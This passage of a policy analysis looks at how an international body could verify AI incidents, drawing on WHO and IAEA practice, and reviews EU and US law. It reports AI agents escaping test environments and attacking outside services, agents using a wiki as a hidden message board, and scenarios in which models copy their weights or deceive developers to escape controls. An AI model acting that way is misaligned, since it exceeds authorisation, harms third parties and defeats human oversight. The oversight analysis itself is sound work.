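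### Why a good filter still raises false alarms

Suppose an AI body receives 1,000 signals in a month, of which 20 describe real incidents. The others are hoaxes, misunderstandings, ordinary software faults and old stories repeated in new articles. The body's first filter flags 90% of the real incidents (its sensitivity) and dismisses 95% of everything else (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for a filter of this kind.

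| | Real incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The filter finds 18 of the 20 incidents, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 signals, which adds 49 false alarms. Of the 67 flagged signals, 18 are real, or about 27%. If five of the original 1,000 had been real, the share would fall to about 8%.

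A body that sent a formal request about all 67 reports would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and governments would soon ignore it. It needs a second check before it writes to any government. An analyst could call the victim, ask for a few log entries and see whether they match the report. If this check keeps 90% of the real incidents and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, about 16 real incidents and five false alarms remain, so roughly three-quarters of the body's 21 requests would concern real incidents.

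The second check misses two more real incidents, bringing the total missed to about four of the original 20. It works this well only if it uses different evidence from the first check.

The filter should be less strict with claims that would be more serious if true. If a report alleges that an agent has copied itself to outside servers, overlooking a true case would be far worse than making a few unnecessary phone calls. For a claim that a chatbot gave a customer bad tax advice, the unnecessary calls would be worse, so the filter can be stricter. The body should also keep the signals it dismisses and re-examine a random sample of them every few months to estimate how many incidents it is missing.

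### Which events deserve a formal request

WHO's two-out-of-four test adapts fairly easily to AI. Analysts could ask these questions about each signal that survives the second check:

- Did the event cause serious harm, or would it have done so without luck or a quick response? Deaths, the loss of an essential service and a large theft would all qualify.
- Did an AI system act without authorisation, or get past controls that should have stopped it?
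- Did the event affect people or computer systems in more than one country, or is it likely to?
- Could it still be going on, or could the same system soon do it again elsewhere?

Two yes answers would lead the body to request an explanation. It should request one automatically after some reports, such as a report that a model has copied its own weights to a place its developer does not control, or that a developer has tried and failed to shut down a model.

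The incidents of 2026 show roughly how this screening would work. The attack on Hugging Face would pass easily because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and could have attacked again. The access to Australia's Medicare portal would pass on the second and third questions, even if the agents did no damage there. The 16,000 contacts with UNCTAD's statistics site crossed a border, but if they proved harmless, the case might fail every other question.

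Developers and governments could use the same test to decide what they must report, as states do under the Regulations. The 27 June alert, after which OpenAI let its cyber test continue, would probably have met the reporting test on the second and fourth questions. No outside body could have asked about the alert, because nobody outside the company knew of it.

### Contact points that can obtain an answer

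Each state would need one office that answers the body at any hour, and each large developer and cloud provider would need a named officer who does the same. The body should test these contacts with unannounced calls and publish the results. The tests would cost almost nothing, and WHO's experience with out-of-date contact details suggests they would be worthwhile.

The national office also needs legal power over companies. Without it, an official can only forward an email to a developer's lawyers, and will usually have only an acknowledgement to send back by the 24-hour deadline. In states with few computer security specialists, the body's own staff would have to help the office prepare its side of the case, including deciding which of the victim's records to copy before they are overwritten.

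### A model clarification request

A clarification request is a formal question to a state or company about a suspected event, with a deadline for the answer. The request below is addressed to the developer of a model that may have broken into a bank. It opens with a short account of the reported event, the times and network addresses from the bank's logs, and the name of the official who will receive the reply. All deadlines run from delivery.

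| Question | What an adequate answer contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know of this event, and is it still going on? | Yes, no or not yet known, with the time of the last activity you have seen | 24 hours |
| What have you shut down, and what is still running? | A list of models, accounts and access keys, with times | 24 hours |
| Have you stopped deleting records that may be relevant? | The systems covered, and the person who gave the order | 24 hours |
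| Which model and which customer account were involved? | Entries in your usage records that match the bank's logs, or a description of the search that found none | 72 hours |
| Who else may be affected? | Other outside systems the agent reached, and the date you warned each owner | 72 hours, then weekly |
| What was the agent told to do, and what could it use? | Its instructions, tools, permissions and safety settings at the time | 14 days |
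| Why did it happen, and who knew of earlier signs? | A cause with supporting records, earlier alerts, and what staff decided about them | 30 days |

Deadlines are short where a delay could let the harm spread, and longer where a rushed answer would be a guess. A respondent may not know the answer at first. If OpenAI had received these questions on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, it would have had to answer "not yet known" the next day, because its staff took four days to make the connection. A request that named the OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records might have helped them make it sooner.

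A company that has not looked can truthfully say, "We have found no evidence that our models were involved." A denial should therefore never close a case by itself. The respondent should have to describe which records it searched, for which dates and by what method, and to correct its answer within 24 hours of learning something new.

The body can also test whether an answer is complete by withholding some of the evidence. Suppose the bank's logs contain 40 intrusions. The body sends the developer details of 30, then asks for every contact between the developer's models and the bank. If the reply includes nine of the ten withheld intrusions, the search was probably thorough, but if it includes only two, either the search was poor or the developer left things out. The test resembles the outside investigators' check for missing transcripts at OpenAI, but the body can run it from its own office.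 It works only if the victim kept good logs and the developer cannot get the withheld details from the victim. For an urgent incident, the body should send everything at once, because stopping the agent matters more than testing the developer's honesty.

An adequate answer deals with every question or states when the rest will follow, describes the search that produced it, and includes details that can be checked against someone else's records. A senior officer should sign it and be liable under national law for a knowingly false statement. Tanzania's 2019 answer would fail on nearly all of these points because it gave a conclusion but withheld the test results.

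When an answer is inadequate, the body should list the gaps, offer technical help and allow another 48 hours. Silence after that should count as a refusal, as the United States once proposed for WHO. The body would then tell other states what it knows, including which questions remain unanswered, so that their banks and hospitals can take precautions. It should not yet call the incident proven, since a refusal to answer is weak evidence of what happened.

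### Asking the state or asking the company

WHO sends its questions to the state where the event is occurring. That works for an outbreak because the patients, the samples and the responsible ministry are normally all in one country. An AI incident can involve several countries. After the theft from the Barbadian bank, a request under WHO's rule would go to Barbados, which does not have the developer's records. The body has to direct its questions to whoever holds the evidence, which may include a third country with legal authority over the data centre where the agent was running.

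The home state can compel an answer, which is the great advantage of going through it. This route also respects the principle that governments are responsible for what happens under their authority, and most governments would insist on this. But the home state has mixed motives, and the process is slow. An official has to understand the request, find the right company and wait for its lawyers, while the agent may still be running.

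A company can reply faster and in more detail, since its engineers can search the logs directly. But unless national law obliges it to answer, it can refuse or choose what to include. Its home state might also forbid the reply, for instance if the records bear on a criminal case or reveal a weakness that the state's agencies want to keep secret. A company that learns of an inquiry before anyone orders it to keep its records could also destroy them.

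The most workable arrangement is probably for the body to send the same request to the company and its government at the same time. The company would send its answers to the 24-hour questions directly to the body, with a copy to its government. The government would be responsible for the complete reply and would have to state whether it had removed anything and on what grounds. If it wanted to block an answer, it would have to do so openly within the deadline. Governments might accept this more readily for the first three questions in the table, which concern stopping the harm and keeping evidence, than for questions about causes and internal warnings.

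This arrangement does not fit two situations. In the first, somebody has downloaded an open model and run it on rented computers. The developer has no logs of what the model did, so the request should go to the cloud provider and to that provider's home state. In the second, the home state has not joined the treaty. The body could then write only to the company, which might still answer if it had promised to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not, and companies willing to sign it might also agree to answer a standard set of questions by fixed deadlines. Such a promise would help most in the first days of an incident, when a company benefits from showing that it has the problem under control, and much less once the body asked what the company's staff had known beforehand.

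## Inspecting a site when the explanation is not adequate

When a government gives WHO an inadequate explanation, WHO can tell other states but cannot send inspectors to check. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites year-round, and its rules cover what happens when a state's explanation does not satisfy it. Many proposals for inspecting AI companies use the IAEA as their model. Its inspectors have settled some hard cases, but in two of the best known, they could do so only after the government that was hiding something had fallen.

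### From routine visits to the Security Council

The IAEA's main inspection powers rest on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Nearly all of these states have signed versions of a standard agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

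The IAEA's most common check is the routine inspection. The operator lists all the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the list with its inspectors' measurements to detect any loss or diversion (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors usually give between one day and one week of notice, and may make some visits unannounced. But they go only to agreed points in facilities that the state has declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site.

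The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to that failure, though each state can choose whether to accept it. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to many more places, including any building on a nuclear site, and lets them take environmental samples. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours to see another building on a site they are already inspecting. Before visiting to follow up an inconsistency, they must let the state explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

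A special inspection is one made in addition to routine inspections, or one that covers places they do not. Under paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may seek one when the state's information, including its explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. It does not have to show that the state has broken any rule. But paragraph 77 requires it to consult the state first, and inspectors can enter additional locations only with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to comply without delay, but inspectors still cannot force their way in.

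The last step is referral. The agency's statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can then impose sanctions, if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision.

### Nuclear accidents come under a different treaty

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify other states at once, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety abroad. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply details such as the likely cause and the weather. It must also promptly answer affected states' requests for more information, though the convention sets no deadline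 in hours.

The convention gives the IAEA no right to check any of this. The state where the accident happened first judges whether it is serious enough to report, and a state that denies an accident faces no inspection under this treaty. For example, no state admitted to being the source of the cloud of radioactive ruthenium that drifted across Europe in 2017.

The IAEA runs both accident reporting and safeguards, but with different staff and powers. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" sometimes treat the two as one system. In March 2026, as war spread in the Middle East, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that its emergency centre was collecting information and that monitoring had so far found no unusual radiation (IAEA (2026)). That work did not help establish where Iran's enriched uranium was. Similarly, an AI body with only a notification treaty could pass on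 a government's account of an incident but would have no right to examine the evidence.

### Romania agreed to an inspection and North Korea refused

In 1992 Romania's new government, formed after the overthrow of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, asked the IAEA for a special inspection. Inspectors found that a laboratory had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The inspection worked well, but it hardly tested the IAEA's power to demand one, because the government wanted the agency to find out what the previous regime had done.

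That test came a year later in North Korea, which had told the agency that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that probably held the waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unconnected to its nuclear programme, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

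A 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had been right to doubt the explanation, and they had found the flaw in it by ordinary laboratory work, but they had no way to make a determined government let them in. The agency has not formally demanded a special inspection anywhere since.

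### What Israel bombed in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and Syria later levelled the site. The IAEA asked for access in 2008. Syria allowed a single visit that June, and inspectors collected samples that contained particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return. The agency could have demanded a special inspection but did not, perhaps because it expected Syria to refuse, as North Korea had.

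Without further access, the agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not reach a conclusion about three other places that seemed connected to it. The Board found Syria non-compliant in June 2011 and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. In February 2012 Syria promised to reply in detail later, and more than 11 years later the agency was still waiting, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024).

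Progress on the case resumed in March 2024, when Grossi met President Bashar al-Assad in Damascus. Syria let inspectors visit two of the three related places that summer and promised a visit to the third. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples taken in 2024 contained uranium from human activity. But only the government that replaced Assad after his fall in December 2024 gave the agency unrestricted access.

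In August 2026 Grossi watched the excavation of the reactor site and saw workers unearth about 73 tons of uranium metal at a previously undeclared location. About 55 tons of it was in fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026). The agency also identified a plant that had made the reactor's fuel and a facility for storing it. On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, 19 years after the bombing.

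The agency remained cautious about the building itself, again using the words "very likely" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The European Union, however, told the Board that the agency had confirmed a reactor under construction (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*, 2026).

The 2011 assessment therefore held up, although the agency had made it after one visit to a levelled site. Access later led the agency to the fuel and the places where Syria had made and stored it, and gave it a way to put the material under safeguards. The Board and the Security Council contributed little to obtaining that access, which Syria granted because its government changed.

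### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA had been asking Iran since 2018 about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed to explain them. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States soon joined, and the agency's inspections stopped.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on the 13th, the day the attacks began. Inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

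In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged, as Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025). They did not return to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with further American and Israeli strikes.

The Board, meanwhile, put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. A statement published by the UK government (2026) says the report was mandatory and that the Board deferred it to give Iran time to choose another course. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three deferrals, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against and can veto action in the Security Council, so Arms Control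 Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers such action unlikely. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not.

Iran says the strikes have made safe access impossible. Its president has said it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 15 November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suspected that the agency's request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever his motive for saying this, a government whose sites have just been bombed has reason to worry about who will read the inspectors'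 report.

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the June 2025 attacks, enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot check (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This finding reflects the limits of the agency's knowledge and is not evidence of diversion.

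### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a stronger power on paper. Any member state that suspects a violation can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, public or private. The accused state has no right to refuse and gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

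The OPCW's voting rule favours inspection. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. An accused state would therefore need 31 votes to block it. At the IAEA, by contrast, a demand for urgent access needs a majority in favour.

The host state gets only 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, but it then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the area to be inspected, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. After the inspectors arrive, they and the state may argue about the area's boundary. The state has to record vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which is a sensible precaution when the evidence is something physical, such as a tank of chemicals.

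Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which is a set of agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question under inspection. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to the presence or absence of particular chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of showing them every room. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has similar rules to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build a weapon.

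No state has requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal how the accuser learned of the suspected site. The accused can respond with a request of its own. If a guilty state cleaned up in time, an inspection that found nothing would help it. The accuser might also have to pay some of the costs if the council decided the request was an abuse of the procedure. States have preferred to raise suspicions privately or to ask for less confrontational missions.

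The 1998 US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. Even so, American chemical companies have accepted routine visits from international inspectors for decades. That weakens the claim that such visits to private firms are unthinkable in the United States, though a chemical plant's secrets are probably easier to hide from inspectors than an AI developer's.

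### The IAEA's powers and WHO's

| | IAEA safeguards | WHO outbreak verification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declared material for routine visits, inadequate information or explanations for special inspections | An unconfirmed report from any source |
| Deadline | Two or 24 hours' notice for complementary access, no fixed deadline for a special inspection | 24 hours for a first reply, none for full details |
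| Right of entry | Yes at declared facilities and, under the Additional Protocol, many other places. Special inspections of further places need the state's agreement | None. Experts come only if the state invites or accepts them |
| Who decides | The agency's staff for ordinary visits, the Board if a state resists | WHO decides whether to ask, the state decides whether to admit anyone |
| Consequence of refusal | A possible finding of non-compliance, then a report to the Security Council | WHO should tell other states what it knows if the risk is large enough |
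| Record in practice | Romania agreed in 1992, North Korea refused in 1993, Syria delayed until its government fell, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since June 2025 | 61% of requests in 2025 got a response within 24 hours. Tanzania never supplied the details WHO wanted in 2019 |

The IAEA normally has much more access than WHO, but the difference narrows when a government decides to resist. WHO can then publish a warning within days, while the IAEA's Board may take months or years to refer the case to the Security Council. During an ongoing AI incident, WHO's faster but weaker response could do more good, because a warning lets other possible victims protect themselves.

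### What a site is when the model runs in a rented data centre

Most of the evidence at a nuclear site is inside its fence, but in the case of the Barbadian bank it could be in half a dozen places. The developer's engineers might work in San Francisco and rent servers in Virginia and Ireland from a cloud company. Both data centres might run identical copies of the model, with software sending each request to whichever has spare capacity. The logs might be stored elsewhere, and the customer who gave the agent its instructions might be in yet another place. The data centre where the agent was running during the theft might hold no useful evidence an hour later.

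An inspection order that named only an address would therefore leave out most of the important evidence. A better order would name a system, an account and a period, and cover every place where the company or its suppliers keep the relevant records, as well as the offices from which staff can access them. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied on transcripts and interviews, and would have learned little from six days of inspecting servers.

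A data centre visit is still worth making for some purposes. Inspectors could check:

- whether the chips match the company's declared inventory, and whether any machines are missing from it
- whether a supposedly isolated network has a physical connection to the outside
- what is on the storage drives, including deleted files that nothing has yet overwritten
- whether a model that the company says it has shut down is still running on a machine that remote tools cannot reach
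- what technicians remember, away from their managers.

Remote inspectors have to rely on the company for most of this information. They can estimate a data centre's activity from satellite images, heat output and electricity use, and they can read any logs the company sends. But the company selects those logs, and they may be as incomplete as OpenAI's first set of transcripts.

Krawec proposes a hardware inventory modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, covering chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates it as hard to achieve for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. It would also be more useful for enforcing limits on computing power than for explaining an incident. Inspectors can't tell what servers are doing by looking at them, so they need someone who can give them access to the computer systems as well as the building.

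Managed access would also have to work differently. The chemical inspectors' rules allow a state to log off its computers, which in a data centre would hide nearly all the evidence. But the host would have good reasons for caution, since the same building may hold the developer's weights and the records of thousands of unrelated customers. A workable arrangement might keep the computers on but limit what inspectors could search for. A company engineer would search for the named account and dates while inspectors watched, with codes replacing other customers' names. The weights would stay where they were. Inspectors would choose some records at random and compare them with the victim's logs. If the company withheld an item, a neutral expert could read it and say only whether it was relevant.

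This protects secrets, but inspectors would depend on the company's own software to find the evidence. The random checks make this less risky, though they won't catch a company that has altered both its records and the tool for searching them, unless the victim's logs happen to contradict the result.

### Why short notice helps so little

Nuclear material is hard to hide in a day because it is heavy and radioactive, and handling it leaves particles that a laboratory can detect years later, as the samples from Syria showed. A government with 24 hours' notice can move some equipment and repaint a room but may still fail to remove the particles.

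A log can disappear in minutes. If a company encrypts its records, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second could copy it to another country in just under half an hour. Even the IAEA's two-hour notice would give a company more than enough time to do either.

Evidence can be lost without bad faith, as OpenAI's rebuilding of its compromised service showed. Staff trying to stop an attack will often wipe machines before any inspector hears of it.

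Deleting files can leave traces, such as backups, cloud bills, or a record of mass deletions an hour after the inspectors called. These traces may show that a company destroyed evidence, but usually not what the evidence contained. The body therefore needs to send a preservation order, an instruction not to delete or alter possible evidence, before it announces a visit. Short notice of the visit is then less important, but it still helps inspectors check whether the company obeyed the order and see hardware and wiring before the company has time to rearrange them.

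For the same reason, an AI body should not copy the IAEA's usual practice of asking for an explanation before seeking access. The Additional Protocol makes an exception for cases where delay would defeat the purpose of the access, and that exception would apply to most AI incidents. The body could request the explanation and order the company to keep its records in the same message.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

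Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" do not all want the same institution. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage names access and credibility as the institution's essential features. Its inspectors would know where the largest data centres are, check that nobody was removing chips or smuggling out weights, and audit the most capable systems against agreed safety standards. An international staff with strict professional rules would provide facts that governments could accept even if they distrust each other.

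Brundage thinks computing power may be easier to track than nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, and one Dutch company, ASML, are critical to the supply of advanced chips, while nine states have nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little uneven because the companies are suppliers and the states are owners, but having so few critical suppliers does make it easier to learn who is buying chips in large numbers.

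Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, wants the UN to be present where companies build and test their models. He notes that American and British government institutes already test models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance. He proposes starting with a small UN evaluation unit and having companies extend these agreements to it.

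He acknowledges that the United States and China show little interest in this, but replies that Washington and Moscow seemed equally unlikely to agree in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. The history supports him only in part, because the standard agreement for inspections under the NPT came in the early 1970s and the Additional Protocol in 1997. The NPT also does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. They have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities, but not their weapons plants. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the states that lead in AI, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

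*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) focuses on enforcement. The IAEA can inspect and report, but sanctions depend on powerful states. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran three years after helping to negotiate it, which badly weakened an arrangement that had given inspectors extensive access. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but tougher measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Wasil also doubts that governments agree enough about the danger of AI. States created the IAEA after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and no AI event has had a comparable effect.

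One reply is that Wasil's examples are mostly failures to act on findings, and that an incident body's first job is to produce them. Wasil himself accepts that the inspectors provided valuable information. The finding on Syria was useful 15 years later, when a new government was willing to act on it. A finding about an AI incident could be useful much sooner, because courts, insurers and customers can act on it without waiting for the Security Council.

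But the reply doesn't help if inspectors cannot get in to make a finding. AI is a harder case than Iran here because the United States and China could each veto any Security Council measure against themselves. The IAEA's final step, referral to the Council, would therefore not work against the two home states that matter most.

Brundage raises a different problem. He wrote during the bombing of Iran, although he says almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country's programme. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to inspect than centrifuges. He calls this the "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own version. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand, and they might never notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed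 the work down.

The problem is harder because there may be little time to respond. The 2015 agreement was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to act. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. He tentatively suggests using trustworthy AI auditors that could watch continuously. The AI agents that helped with the outside inquiry at OpenAI made mistakes, which is some reason for caution.

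The "last mile" is less of an obstacle after an incident than before one. To prevent harm, an inspector has to find out whether any company anywhere has switched off a safeguard. An inspector investigating the theft from the bank already has a date, some network addresses and perhaps the name of a model, so they can check whether that model's safeguards were on that afternoon. The answer may well be in a configuration file, but the inspector can read it only if it still exists and the company's home state allows access.

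Krawec asks which of the IAEA's tools would be useful without a new agency, leaving aside whether to found one. Of the 24 she examines, she rates a shared database of public information as the easiest to build, because it needs no government's or company's consent, followed by voluntary reports from developers. She also recommends adopting the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and what outsiders publish. All this could begin immediately and would make a false explanation easier to detect, but it would not give inspectors access to a site.

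## Giving the body its own powers, or relying on national authorities

If a developer refuses to share its logs, an investigator needs help from someone with legal power over the developer. States could arrange this in three ways. In a national-authority design, the international body asks the questions and a national regulator compels the developer to answer. In an aviation design, one state runs the investigation and the other states concerned have a right to join it, as they do after an air crash. In a treaty-access design, the body's own inspectors have a right to see the evidence, and each member state writes that right into its law.

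An international body could start soonest by relying on national authorities, because some regulators already have the necessary powers. The European Union has the strongest powers, and its record since August 2026 gives some idea of what an international body could expect from such a partner.

### What the EU can demand from a developer

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. The article sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

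Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the cause. An international body should copy that rule. The rule has had little effect so far, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

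Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can also request information from the provider of a general-purpose model, stating its purpose and a deadline. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access that may include source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

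Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A company can be fined for withholding access or giving a misleading answer, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

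The July rules are stricter about independence than OpenAI's arrangement with its outside investigators. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, which accepted free use of OpenAI's models, might still qualify, but the Commission would have to consider that relationship first.

These powers would only partly cover the theft from the Barbadian bank. They apply to the model's provider, so the customer who instructed the agent and the cloud company that hosted it could ignore an Article 91 request. The Commission can also use them only to check compliance with the Act or investigate a risk to the EU. The harm in Barbados would not be enough by itself, but the Commission could argue that the model might also steal from a bank in the EU.

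### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data.

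In early September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German site for software developers. OpenAI's agents had used the site as a message board between May and July, and four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A spokesman declined to say when the report arrived. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

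By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the Euronews report).

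On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, the Commission sent more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

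That is slow for a regulator that can impose such large fines. Lack of legal power explains the delay only until 2 August. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and much of its work is unrelated to incidents. An international body that relied on the Office would therefore need a firm commitment on how quickly it would pass on the body's questions, and probably a few staff there dedicated to that work.

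### Models that nobody has put on sale

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed break-ins that began during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and an agent that escapes from a closed test does not obviously fit it.

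Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (both in The New Indian Express). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

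The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is about the hardest case for the Commission, since OpenAI never planned to release it. The Commission may well win the argument that its powers cover such a model, but a company that wanted to delay an inquiry could take the question to court while its logs grew older. An international agreement could avoid this problem by basing its scope on the event, covering any AI system that reached someone else's computers without permission, whether or not the system was on sale.

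### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes mainly from state law. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

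The Californian definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A $20 million theft from a bank would meet neither test. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. But that heading excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack didn't qualify.

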